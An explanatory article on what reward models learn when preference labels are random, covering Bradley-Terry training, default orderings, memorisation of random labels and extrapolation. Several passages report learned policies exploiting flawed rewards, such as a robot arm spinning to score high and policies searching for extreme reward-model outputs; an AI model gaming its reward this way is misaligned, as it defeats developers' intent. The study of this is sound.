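# What reward models learn when their preference labels carry no information

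## What does it mean for preference labels to carry no information?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number representing the response's quality. Developers of chat assistants train reward models because quality is much easier to judge by comparison than to write down as a rule. An annotator, human or machine, looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the mark make up a preference pair. After training on many thousands of these pairs, the reward model replaces the annotators and supplies the scores that developers use to train or select a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

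All of this depends on the labels being related to the responses. Annotators tire, misread, disagree and click at random, so in practice the relationship is weak. In the limiting case, the labels are unrelated to the responses. This case is useful to study because if a reward model trained on such labels still systematically favours some responses over others, the pattern must have come from something other than the annotators' judgement.

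### From base model to score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers start with a base model, a language model that has already been through pretraining and often instruction tuning. As the base model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers at each token, called the hidden state. Developers add a reward head, usually a single linear layer, which computes the text's score by multiplying each number in the last token's hidden state by a weight and adding up the results. The head's weights usually start at random values, and all the other weights come from the base model.

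*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a reward model trained for one pass over the data. The model consists of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 72 billion parameters, and a linear predictor on the last hidden layer. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that longer schedules did no better. Lambert says that one pass is common practice, to avoid overfitting.

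To turn scores into predictions about labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how comparisons come out. For responses A and B with scores r(A) and r(B),

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. Only the margin enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 5 means nothing until there is another score to set it against. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label actually observed:

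loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the reward model scores a short, correct answer at 1.2 and a rambling one at 0.4. The margin is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model assigns a 69% probability to the short answer being preferred. If the label favors the short answer, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If it favors the rambling one, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17. The training step moves the margin toward the label in both cases, but more strongly in the second because the prediction was further off. The calculation is the same whether the label was chosen by a careful expert or by a coin flip.

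A trained reward model has two main uses. The simpler one is best-of-n, which samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, best-of-n keeps the first. It would keep the same response if every score were a thousand times smaller, because only the order of the scores matters.

The other use is to train a language model, called the policy in this role, to produce responses that score well. Left to itself, this training can push the policy a long way from sensible text, so developers subtract a KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average log-ratio between the probability that the trained policy gives to its responses and the probability that the starting policy gave to them. The objective is then

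average score − β × KL(trained policy, starting policy),

and Lambert derives the policy that maximises it: each response keeps its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), after which one rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In this use the size of the margin does matter. Take the two answers about the sky, equally probable at the start, with their margin of 0.8. When β is 1, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring answer about 2.2 times the probability of the other. When β is 0.1 the factor is nearly 3,000. A weak penalty can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour, and nothing in the formula depends on where the difference came from.

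### Random, noisy, ambiguous, beside the point

Preference labels carry no information when they are statistically independent of what the two responses say, so that each response has a one-half probability of being preferred. Tossing a coin for each pair produces such labels. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response is perfectly predictable but also produces such labels, provided the interface randomizes which response appears on the left and the dataset records only which one won.

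Independence is a property of the process that generates the labels, and a finite set of independent labels can still correlate with features of the responses by chance. If coin tosses decide the labels for 1,000 pairs, the longer response will win about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16. In a given dataset it may well win 520 times, and the training data will then slightly favor longer responses.

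An explicit tie differs from a label chosen by coin toss. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, encode "no preference" as a label split equally between the two options. This label means that an annotator compared the two and preferred neither. A coin toss picks a winner for every pair, even when one response is plainly worse.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used HelpSteer2, a dataset whose labels have seven levels, from a strong preference for one response through a tie to a strong preference for the other. In their most extreme condition, they replaced every training label with a uniform random draw from the seven levels, so the labels did not depend on the responses.

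Partly flipped labels are a much milder affair, although the word "noise" covers both. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, took the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of conversations with a chosen and a rejected response, and swapped the two in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of pairs. At 30%, a rule that matched all the original labels would still match about 700 of every 1,000 swapped ones, where coin tosses would give 500 or so. A large dataset makes that gap easy to detect. In the units of information theory, a clean binary label carries one bit about which response the annotator preferred. With 10% of labels flipped it carries 0.53 bits, with 30% flipped 0.12, and only at 50% does the figure reach zero. Past that point it climbs again: a dataset with every label reversed is as informative as the original, though a reward model trained on it would favour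 the wrong responses. (Real labels can be noisy before anyone tampers with them; Wu's own participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on 56.1% of pairs.)

Labels can also be free of error and still not show which rule a reward model should learn, because several rules fit them equally well. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the example movements, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Preferences over such movements fit both "reduce the distance between spoon and mouth" and "reduce the signed difference in position", which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The learned reward followed the signed difference, and the robot trained on it moved the spoon toward the patient's head and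 even behind it. The same problem occurs with text when two qualities always appear together. If the more accurate response in every pair is also the longer one, the labels don't show whether accuracy or length was preferred. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes the problem to the form of the data, since a preference label records which response won but not which of its qualities made it win.

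More labels of the same kind may not help. Knox and colleagues studied the standard assumption in robotics and game-playing that people prefer whichever stretch of behaviour collects more reward. They proved that, under this assumption, even an infinite and exhaustive set of preferences can fail to identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. This can happen, for example, when the preferences contain no noise.

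Finally, labels may carry information about something other than quality. Lambert describes the preference data for two open models, SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3. Their developers took the chosen response from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. These pairs train a policy directly, without a separate reward model, but they have the form that a reward model would need. The label always identifies which model wrote which response. It also tracks quality on average, since the larger model usually writes better, but it carries no information about quality on pairs where both models answer equally well. A network trained on those pairs can still learn other differences, such as the larger model's habits of phrasing and layout. Labels assigned by coin toss contain no such pattern, so results about one kind of label don't necessarily apply to the other.

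### Flip rates and replacement rates

Published noise levels are easy to misread because researchers count in two ways. Some reverse a share of the labels, which is the flip rate. Others discard a share and put random draws in their place, which is the replacement rate. A random draw from two options matches the discarded label half the time, so for binary labels

flip rate = replacement rate / 2.

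Replacing half the labels on 1,000 preference pairs with random ones changes only about 250 labels, because about half of the 500 new labels match the old ones. About three quarters of all the labels therefore stay the same.

| Replacement rate | Flip rate | Information left per binary label |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 bit |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.46 bits |
| 50% | 25% | 0.19 bits |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.05 bits |
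| 100% | 50% | none |

Wu counts flipped labels and Afsharrad and colleagues count replaced labels, so "50%" means pure noise in Wu's paper but a weakened, usable signal in the other. When a uniform draw from the seven-level scale replaces a label that favoured response A, the new label has a 3/7 chance of favouring B, a 3/7 chance of still favouring A, and a 1/7 chance of being a tie. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses about 21% of preferences and turns another 7% into ties.

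A high corruption rate does not by itself show that labels carry no information, either. Afsharrad and colleagues also ran a condition in which they moved each label one step up or down the scale. At a rate of 100%, this changes most of the dataset but never turns a preference for A into a preference for B, because one step from "slightly better" leads at worst to a tie.

### Three senses of "learn"

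Whether a reward model can learn anything from uninformative labels depends on what counts as learning, and three different measurements go by that name.

One measure is fit to the training pairs, meaning how often the model gives the higher score to the response marked as preferred. A network with enough capacity and enough passes over the data might fit even labels assigned by coin toss, by memorising individual pairs.

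Another measure is how well the model ranks new pairs, which researchers usually report as accuracy on held-out comparisons with trustworthy labels. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Memorising random training labels doesn't help, because the label on one pair has no bearing on any other pair.

The remaining sense is steering. A reward model steers a policy if training or selecting on its scores moves the policy's responses in a consistent direction, good or bad. Tien and colleagues show how much this can differ from the other two senses. In their task of moving a robot arm to a target, the learned reward ranked 95.4% of training pairs and 96.6% of test pairs correctly. The policy trained on it spun the arm at high speed and reached the target in 10% of attempts, against 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. The spinning policy scored 45.0 on the learned reward and the policy trained on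 the true reward scored 3.4, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than from poor optimisation.

Conversely, a perfectly accurate reward model can leave a policy almost unchanged, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Their analysis depends on reward variance, the spread of scores over the responses that the policy is likely to produce. Their lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the bound ten times longer. Multiplying every score by a constant also changes the variance, and developers often normalise scores before training a policy, so scores that look negligible on the reward model's own scale may not be negligible during training.

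For random labels, the most important distinction is between ranking responses by quality and steering which responses get selected. If the longer response is better in exactly 500 of 1,000 test pairs, a reward model that always scores the longer response higher has an accuracy of 50%, which is chance. But when it is used for best-of-16, it selects the longest of the sixteen responses on every prompt. Chance accuracy rules out a useful ranking of quality on that test, but the reward model can still have a default ordering, meaning a ranking it produces without having learned it from informative labels.

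A default ordering has an axis and a sign. The axis is the feature along which the scores vary, such as length, and the sign determines which end of the axis scores higher. If one reward model scores the longest responses highest and another scores the shortest highest, they share an axis but differ in sign.

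## What does the training loss reward when the labels are random?

If coin tosses decide the labels and the data is unlimited, the training loss is lowest when the reward model gives both responses in every pair the same score. The loss therefore favours no default ordering. Real reward models can still end up with one because their datasets are finite and their training starts from particular initial weights.

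### The ideal margin is zero

Take one pair with margin m and let a coin decide its label. Half the time the loss is −log σ(m), and half the time it is −log σ(−m). The average works out to

average loss = log 2 + log cosh(m/2).

The function cosh equals 1 at zero and grows in both directions, so the average loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where it is 0.693. A margin of 1 raises it to 0.813 and a margin of 2 to 1.127, whichever response the margin favours. The loss rises because a confident prediction is wrong half the time when the labels are random, and it adds more to the loss when it is wrong than it removes when it is right.

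Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true probability that a response wins and the model's prediction. That divergence is zero only when the two probabilities agree, so the best reward model reproduces the true probabilities whenever some set of scores can. With random labels, every true probability is one half, which a model can always reproduce by giving all responses the same score.

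The result covers only pairs that the data collection could have produced. The loss sets no target for responses unlike any in the dataset, and policy training can push a policy toward such responses. The result also allows scores to differ between prompts, since training compares only responses to the same prompt.

A zero margin can also occur when one response is far better than the other. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of an annotator's choice as a default tendency plus the product of the annotator's attention and the difference in true reward. If the default is zero, the annotator is equally likely to choose either response when attention is zero or when the responses are equally good. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as equal reward, and more labels of the same kind will not distinguish them.

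### What changes with a finite dataset

Each random label pushes the margin on its pair toward the response it marks as preferred, and these pushes cancel only on average. Repeated comparisons of the same responses would help them cancel. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a design in which every response in a set is compared with every other, and each response's score is the share of comparisons it wins. When the labels are noisy but informative, the true reward of the top-scoring response approaches the highest in the set as the set grows. The paper's experiments use a layout closer to ordinary preference data, with 600 sampled responses per prompt split into 300 separate pairs, so each response appears in only one comparison. With data like this, a reward model can average over many labels only through features that different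 responses share, such as length or the use of bullet points.

The effect is simplest to calculate for a linear reward head on a frozen base model. If φ is the features of a response (the hidden state that the head receives) and w is the head's weights, the score is w·φ. The margin between two responses is then w·d, where d is the difference between their features. As *Reviving The Classics* (2025) observes, training the head is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as inputs. Whatever the two responses have in common, such as the topic of the question, cancels out of d.

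Let S be the second-moment matrix of these differences, the average of d dᵀ over the pairs. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular axes in feature space, and each eigenvalue λ is the mean squared difference along its axis. The two responses in a pair typically differ by about 3 units along an axis with eigenvalue 9 and by about 1 unit along an axis with eigenvalue 1.

### After one step

Give each pair a label y of +1 if the coin picks the first response and −1 if it picks the second. With all weights at zero, the model predicts one half for every pair. One gradient step of size η over n pairs then moves the weights to

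w = (η/2n) × (y₁d₁ + y₂d₂ + … + yₙdₙ).

This is a sum of feature differences with random signs. Its average over possible coin tosses is zero and its covariance is η²S/4n, so the weight on an axis with eigenvalue λ has variance η²λ/4n. The effect on a new pair also depends on how much the two responses differ along the axis, which brings in a second factor of λ. Each axis therefore adds

η²λ²/4n

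to the variance of the margin. A high-variance axis picks up a larger random weight, and that weight also acts on larger differences.

### After many steps

Suppose instead that training continues until the loss stops falling, with no regularisation and many more pairs than features. The fitted weights are then the maximum likelihood estimate. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) summarises the classical theory before extending it. In the classical theory, the covariance of the fitted weights is the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. For coin-toss labels the Fisher information equals nS/4, so the covariance of the weights is about (4/n)S⁻¹. The weight on an axis has variance 4/(nλ), and multiplying by λ gives a contribution of 4/n on every axis.

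Between these extremes, while margins are small, t steps of gradient descent give a contribution of about

(4/n) × (1 − (1 − ηλ/4)ᵗ)².

The table applies this formula to a model with two axes, whose eigenvalues are 9 and 1, using a step size of 0.1.

| Steps | Contribution of the λ = 9 axis, as a share of 4/n | Contribution of the λ = 1 axis, as a share of 4/n | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.0006 | 81 to 1 |
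| 10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 17 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Convergence | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

A penalty on large weights has much the same effect as stopping early. Adding (ρ/2)|w|² to the loss multiplies each axis's converged contribution by (λ/(λ + 4ρ))². With ρ = 1, the contributions of the two axes have a ratio of about 12 to 1, and the ratio rises back toward 81 to 1 as the penalty grows.

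Short or regularised training on random labels therefore favours the axes along which responses already differ most. Training usually lasts one pass, but whether that is short depends on the axis, because an axis gets close to its final contribution only once ηλt/4 is well above 1. Length is a plausible high-variance axis, since two answers to the same question rarely have the same length, but this has to be measured for each base model.

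### How large the chance ordering can be

At convergence, the contributions to the margin variance add up to 4p/n for p features and n training pairs. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features in its hidden state. A linear head trained to convergence on random labels for HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs would have a margin variance of about 0.10 on new pairs. The typical margin would be about 0.32, so the model would predict that one response wins with a probability of about 58%, even though its training labels carried no information. Best-of-n sampling would still select the response with the highest score, because it ignores the size of the margin.

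With fewer pairs the problem gets worse. In *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur, Chen and Candès (2017) studied logistic regression on coin-toss labels with normally distributed inputs. When there are more than half as many features as examples, some set of weights almost certainly fits every label, and the loss keeps falling as those weights grow without limit. With 4,096 features, this happens below 8,192 pairs. The standard significance test becomes unreliable well before that point. In a simulation with 1,200 features and 4,000 coin-toss labels, it produced far too many small p-values, so an analyst who trusted it would have concluded that many irrelevant features mattered.

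Equal contributions at convergence also require the new pairs to resemble the training pairs. If the mean squared difference along an axis was λ in training and is λ′ among a policy's responses, the axis contributes 4λ′/(nλ). An axis whose mean squared difference rises from 1 to 9 contributes 36/n, nine times as much as an axis that stayed the same. Full training removes the advantage of high-variance axes on pairs like those in training, but it leaves large random weights on axes along which the training pairs barely varied. Pukdee and colleagues reach a related conclusion for informative labels. Their bound on the error of a linear reward model gets looser as the comparisons vary less along their least-varied direction.

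### Random labels choose an axis but not a sign

Reversing every randomly assigned label gives a dataset that was exactly as probable as the original, and a linear head trained on it from zero ends up with weights −w instead of w. A run in which longer responses score higher is therefore exactly as probable as one in which shorter responses do. The eigenvalues determine how strongly each axis is likely to affect the scores, but the effect is equally likely to be positive or negative.

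*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a different argument for why reward models follow these axes. It subtracts the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses, approximates the loss near zero, and concludes that the best weights w line up with an eigenvector. The derivation leaves a constant c unspecified, but c is −1/4, so a nonzero w would require the covariance matrix to have a negative eigenvalue, which no covariance matrix has. The only solution is therefore w = 0, which again gives a zero margin. Under random labels, the weight on the axes comes from sampling noise.

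Luo and colleagues used the highest-variance axis alone as the reward head on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model. It scored 73.5% on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, against 73.3% for a head trained on the labels. The backbone had already gone through reward training, so there is good reason to expect quality to be a major axis of its features, and less reason to expect this in an ordinary base model. Luo and colleagues also note that an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so one has to consider both w and −w.

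Recent theory on noisy preferences confirms the symmetry. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They analyse a limited number of training steps, not training to convergence. They prove that at a flip rate of one half, the expected error on new pairs is exactly one half, regardless of the number of samples or how distinct the two groups of examples are.

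That figure is an average over possible sets of labels. One trained model might rank 60% of new pairs correctly and one with the reverse ordering 40%, which averages to chance. Im and Li also fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements about AI behaviour and found accuracy curves with the predicted shape, but each curve averages ten runs, which would hide strong orderings in opposite directions.

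### What could make the sign consistent

If many reward models trained on random labels all favoured longer responses, something other than the labels would have to explain it. One candidate is the function that the network computes before training. A random head already ranks responses, and if its weights all have the same variance, each axis contributes in proportion to its eigenvalue λ. Training on random labels gradually erodes this initial ranking, fastest on the high-variance axes. In the example with a step size of 0.1, ten steps leave about 8% of the initial weight on the axis with eigenvalue 9 and 78% on the axis with eigenvalue 1.

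Runs that share a random seed for the head would share whatever remains of the starting scores, even if their labels differ. The sign of what remains would agree across seeds only if the starting scores depended on the pretrained weights, for instance if developers used the base model's probability of answering "good" as the score. DPO removes these starting differences because its implicit reward compares the trained policy's probabilities with the base model's, and is therefore zero for every response at the start of training.

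A regulariser can preserve the starting function for longer. Suppose the penalty is (ρ/2)|w − w₀|², which measures distance from the starting weights w₀ rather than from zero. With unlimited coin-toss labels, the weight on each axis settles at 4ρ/(λ + 4ρ) of its starting value. For ρ = 1, that is 31% on the axis with eigenvalue 9 and 80% on the axis with eigenvalue 1. More data shrinks the ordering produced by chance in the labels, but not the ordering retained from w₀. A regulariser that holds the scores close to some output of the base model would also preserve an ordering, and the same end of each axis would score higher in every run. A regulariser that only preserves the base model's hidden states keeps the axes in place, but a random head still determines which end scores higher.

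The remaining possibility is that the labels are not really random. In Xing's model, an annotator who ignores quality can still have a default tendency, such as preferring concise answers or a familiar format. If each response has a fixed amount of this default appeal, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry score equals that appeal. The reward model then learns a perfectly consistent ordering from labels that carry no information about reward.

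With enough labels, even a very small bias can determine whether the model learns to prefer longer or shorter responses. Suppose the longer response wins 50.5% of the time. By Xing's lower bound, any method needs at least 8,100 labels to tell this bias from its opposite with at most a 5% chance of error. With 1,000 pairs, the sign of the learned preference would still be close to a coin toss. With 160,800 pairs, the standard deviation of the longer response's win rate is about 0.125 percentage points, so a bias of half a point is four standard deviations, and nearly every run would get the same sign. A larger dataset weakens the chance ordering but makes small biases in the labelling easier to learn.

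Language models used as annotators are an obvious place to look for such biases. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) finds that a judge's effect on the learned reward depends on how its errors correlate with the features. Errors that cancel out over an ordinary sample of pairs may not cancel out when developers select which pairs to label. A judge could therefore pass a check on an ordinary sample even though its labels on the selected pairs favour one end of an axis.

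### When the whole network trains

Developers usually train all the weights of a reward model, not only the head. If the weights move very little, the linear analysis still applies, but the features are now the sensitivities of the score to every weight in the network, so there are billions of features and far fewer pairs. The converged result of 4/n per axis no longer holds, because it requires many more pairs than features, and a network this size may simply fit the random labels. The early-training result carries over more easily, although the axes now depend partly on the random head, because the head's weights determine how much a change deeper in the network affects the score.

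Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, cautions that results for this regime may explain why training converges without explaining how networks learn features. When features change during training, reversing the labels no longer exactly reverses the result. A model with two weights shows why. Let the score be a × b × x, and let g be half the average of label times feature difference. Ignoring for a moment the loss's pull toward zero, one step turns the product ab into

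ab + ηg(a² + b²) + η²g²ab.

Flipping the labels reverses the sign of the middle term, but the last term enlarges the starting score whatever the labels are. For random labels, g² averages only λ/4n, so in a large dataset the pull toward zero should outweigh this enlargement. That is less certain with few pairs and large steps.

The advantage of high-variance axes also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a widely used one, rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so on the first step all weights move by about the same amount. If the axes coincide with individual features, each axis's contribution after that step is proportional to λ rather than λ², and the ratio in the worked example is 9 to 1 instead of 81 to 1.

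One theorem does cover deep networks whose features change. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) prove in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that after training on random labels, the first layer's weights average zero and their covariance has the same axes as the covariance of the inputs. This result again determines the axes but not the signs, and it holds for any number of training steps. The proof uses a symmetry argument that requires normally distributed inputs centred on zero and starting weights with no preferred direction. A reward model built on a pretrained network does not meet the second condition, because pretraining has given its weights preferred directions. The symmetry therefore no longer forces the average to zero, and the same sign could recur across runs even with perfectly random labels.

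## What do neural networks fit when trained on random labels?

Neural networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, even with their usual training settings. The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers, where each label names an image's class, such as "cat" or "truck". In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, which are divided into ten classes, and replaced every label with a class drawn at random.

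| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.7 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.2 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

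The networks trained on random labels did no better on the test set than guessing among ten classes, which gives 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. It still fitted about 90% with regularisers, which are techniques such as weight decay meant to limit overfitting. However, AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels.

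The loss took longer to start falling than it did with true labels, because the network had to be trained on the same arbitrary labels for several passes before it began to fit them. Fitting then finished quickly. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks used whatever information remained and memorised the rest. They still fitted all the labels, but test error rose steadily with the share of random ones.

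### Why the weights line up with the data

We can infer little about a network's trained weights from its perfect training accuracy. Maennel and colleagues proved more in the theorem in the previous section: under random labels, the first layer's weights vary along the same axes as the inputs. Their proof uses reflection symmetry.

Suppose each input consists of two independent measurements, both normally distributed around zero, with a spread of 3 in the first and 1 in the second. If we reverse the sign of the first measurement in every training example, the new dataset is exactly as probable as the old one, because the distribution is symmetric and the labels are unrelated to the inputs. If we also reverse the sign of the first starting weight in every first-layer neuron, the new starting weights are exactly as probable as the originals. A neuron multiplies each measurement by its weight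 and adds the products, so reversing both signs leaves its output unchanged. Training then takes the same steps as before, except that each first-layer neuron's first weight always has the opposite sign.

Every result of training is therefore as probable as its mirror image. The mirror image reverses the sign of the first weight and of the product of the two weights, so both average zero. This makes the two weights uncorrelated, so their covariance has the same axes as the covariance of the inputs. The argument doesn't determine how much the weights vary along each axis.

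Patches of real images are not normally distributed, but the alignment still occurred on CIFAR-10 throughout training. It also occurred with true labels, probably because a patch of a few pixels contains almost no information about the class of the whole image.

Maennel and colleagues then found that as the variance of the inputs along an axis increases, the variance of the weights along that axis first rises and then falls. They suggest, without proving it, that the network learns faster along high-variance axes but that later training limits any axis that would dominate the layer's output. The linear reward head behaves similarly. After ten steps with a step size of 0.1 in the earlier example, its weight variance is largest at an eigenvalue of about 5.

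Networks trained on different sets of random labels seem to learn much the same axes. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, trained image networks on two independent random labellings of ImageNet. The covariances of the weights were very similar up to about the fifth layer. Between networks trained on random and true labels, the similarity was only about 0.2, where 1 is the most one could expect. However, these runs used flipped and cropped copies of the images, which teach a network to group such copies together whatever the labels are. The comparison also ignored signs, so it can't show whether two networks would favour the same end of an axis.

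### Faster training afterwards, but poorer features

Training a network on random labels can speed up its later training. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard image network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 new images. The second round went faster than training from scratch, whether the new labels were true or random. Larger weights alone can speed up training, so the researchers scaled the weights back to their original size before the second round, and it was still faster.

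To test whether alignment was responsible, they replaced a small network's trained first-layer weights with random ones that had the same covariance. This recovered almost the whole gain. They also skipped the random-label training and built the weights of three layers from the axes of the data. After 100 steps on true labels, that network had a test accuracy of 40%, compared with 31% for a network with ordinary initial weights. After 1,000 steps, the accuracies were 56% and 53%.

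The same procedure slowed later training when the scale of the starting weights and the number of random classes were different. The problem was mostly in the later layers, whose units output zero whenever their input is negative. After the switch to new data, many of these units were inactive on nearly every image. An inactive unit contributes nothing and receives no gradient, so the network had less capacity. Wider layers reduced the problem.

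Umar, Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, found that training on random labels can make a network's features less useful even without this slowdown. They trained a network with one hidden layer on random labels for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and used its hidden features to train a classifier on the true labels. The classifier did worse than one built on untrained random features, though the gap narrowed in larger networks. This result is compatible with the faster later training that Maennel and colleagues saw, because they let the features keep changing. Their VGG16 networks also ended with lower test accuracy on true labels than networks trained from scratch.

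### Shared patterns usually come before exceptions

When only some labels are wrong, networks usually learn the general pattern before they memorise the exceptions. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, and fell as they fitted the rest.

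Small language models learn in the same order. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong answers. By step 4,000, the model predicted the correct first digit on nearly all of the corrupted sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong answers in its training data. In about half of these cases, the correct digit could still be read from the second layer, and the memorised digit replaced it only in the last layers.

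Pretrained models can go through similar stages. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, on noisy labels to recognise names in text. They identified a phase of fitting, then one of settled performance, then one of memorisation.

Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, and the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly earlier than the correct ones. The same happened on MNIST. Both experiments used the whole dataset for each training step, and Liu and Lu suggest that wrong labels then produce a larger gradient per example. Reward models usually train on small batches, so this exception may not apply to them, but it is a reason not to assume that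 stopping early always avoids memorisation.

A network can memorise many wrong labels and still contain the general rule. With 80% of the labels wrong, Liu and Lu recovered near-perfect test accuracy by keeping only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights. This would not work with uninformative labels, because there is no general rule for the network to learn from them.

### Far from the training data

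The training loss doesn't constrain a network's predictions on responses unlike the training data, but those predictions can still follow a pattern. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs often move toward the best constant guess, the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. They observed this on eight datasets, mostly of images but including Amazon reviews.

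In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for naming an image's class. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction for naming any class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the images got noisier, the predictions moved toward −3.5 for each class and 0 for declining.

Trained layers respond strongly to a limited set of directions in their input, and unfamiliar inputs tend to fall outside them. The signal from such inputs therefore shrinks from layer to layer, until the output depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the biases together produced an output close to the best constant guess.

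For a reward model trained on random labels, the best constant guess is a margin of zero, or indifference. For real scores to behave this way, three things would have to hold:

- **The signal has to shrink.** Language models normally rescale the hidden state just before the head, so its length can't simply fade away. The score would have to shrink because the hidden state turned away from the directions that the head responds to. Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in small image networks with normalisation layers, which is encouraging but not a test of language models.
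- **The remaining differences have to be unimportant.** A tiny margin still gives best-of-n a winner.
- **Nothing can be searching for high scores.** On images altered to fool a classifier, the signal grew and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. A policy trained against a reward model also searches for inputs that produce extreme outputs.

Ordinary inputs can also break the pattern. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs predicted higher ages as speckled noise increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Similarly, if a reward model's scores have come to depend on length, it could give a response far longer than any in training a more extreme score instead of a neutral one.

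Pretraining changes which constant a model predicts by default. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained Llama 2 7B to predict whether an answer was correct, with a reward of 1 or 0 for each answer. Half the answers to familiar questions were correct. When the training answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct, predictions on new unfamiliar questions moved toward 1, and when they were all incorrect, predictions moved toward 0. The default therefore came from the unfamiliar training examples rather than the average reward over all examples.

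If coin tosses decide every label, both averages are one half and the prediction is still indifference. The difference matters when annotators guess only on hard prompts. A reward model could then become indifferent on hard prompts while still ranking responses to easy ones. A small bias in how annotators guess could also become the model's default for unfamiliar inputs.

### From image classes to preference pairs

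A reward model has the capacity to memorise random preferences. A random choice among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so the random CIFAR-10 labels contained about 166,000 bits in all. Coin-toss labels for HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs contain almost as much, at one bit each. A reward model with 8 billion weights has about 5,000 times as many weights as the small Inception network that memorised the CIFAR-10 labels.

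Unlike class labels, preference labels must be consistent with a single ranking for a reward model to fit them all. If coin tosses decide all three comparisons among responses A, B and C, the labels have a one-in-four chance of forming a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No set of scores can fit a cycle. Cycles are rare in ordinary preference data because most responses appear in only one pair.

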